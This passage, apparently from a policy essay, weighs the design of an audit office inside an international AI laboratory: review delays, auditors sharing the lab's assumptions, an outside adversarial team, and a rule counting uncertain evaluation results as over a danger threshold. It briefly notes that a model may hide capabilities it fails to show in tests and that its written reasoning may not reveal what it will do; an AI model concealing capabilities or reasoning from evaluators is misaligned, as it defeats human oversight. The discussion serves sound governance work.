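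The best way to limit delay is to keep the office out of most of the laboratory's work. Its quick reviews would cover only the few claims on which a release depends, and it could begin them while the laboratory was still testing. If the office missed its own deadline, the governments could vote without its review. Some delay would remain, and it would do the most harm if rivals were close behind. But Forethought wants an international project partly because it could slow down at dangerous moments, and suggests that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. A laboratory able to slow down in this way could also wait three weeks for a review.

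A more troubling objection is that the auditors would think like the people they audit, because they would have studied the same subjects and often worked at the same companies. Before the 2008 crisis, the IMF's evaluators did not challenge its economists' belief that large banks in rich countries were safe. AI auditors might share a similar belief with the laboratory's staff, perhaps that a model's written reasoning reveals what it will do.

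Hiring some people from other fields would help, since a security specialist or a biologist may question things that AI researchers take for granted. The office could also give a small outside team the same evidence and pay it to argue that the model is dangerous, however convincing management's case looks. Neither remedy would reliably expose a mistake that the whole field is making. But the outside team would at least write down the strongest case against a release before the governments vote, and the IMF had nothing like that before the crisis.

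The most serious danger is that a favorable report would make the governments too confident. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but a model that fails the test may still be able to do it. Ministers may remember only that the auditors found no problem. If they would otherwise have delayed the release, the office could make a bad decision more likely. The usual reply is that management would reassure them even without an audit office, but that holds only if they were going to approve the release anyway.

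Auditing could also make a joint laboratory look safer than it is, and so help to get it built. The forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that governments should first agree on limits that nobody may cross and on ways to verify them, and only then create an institution. An audit office inside one laboratory would not check the others, so it can't replace such an agreement.

The governments could guard against some of this false confidence by deciding in advance how to treat uncertain results. For instance, they could count a model as over the threshold whenever the threshold falls within the office's plausible range. In the example, the range of 16 to 28 percent includes the 20 percent threshold, so the laboratory could not release the model to the public until somebody produced better evidence. This rule would sometimes delay a harmless model. It would also give management a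 reason to test more thoroughly before asking for a vote, because a vague result would no longer count in its favor.
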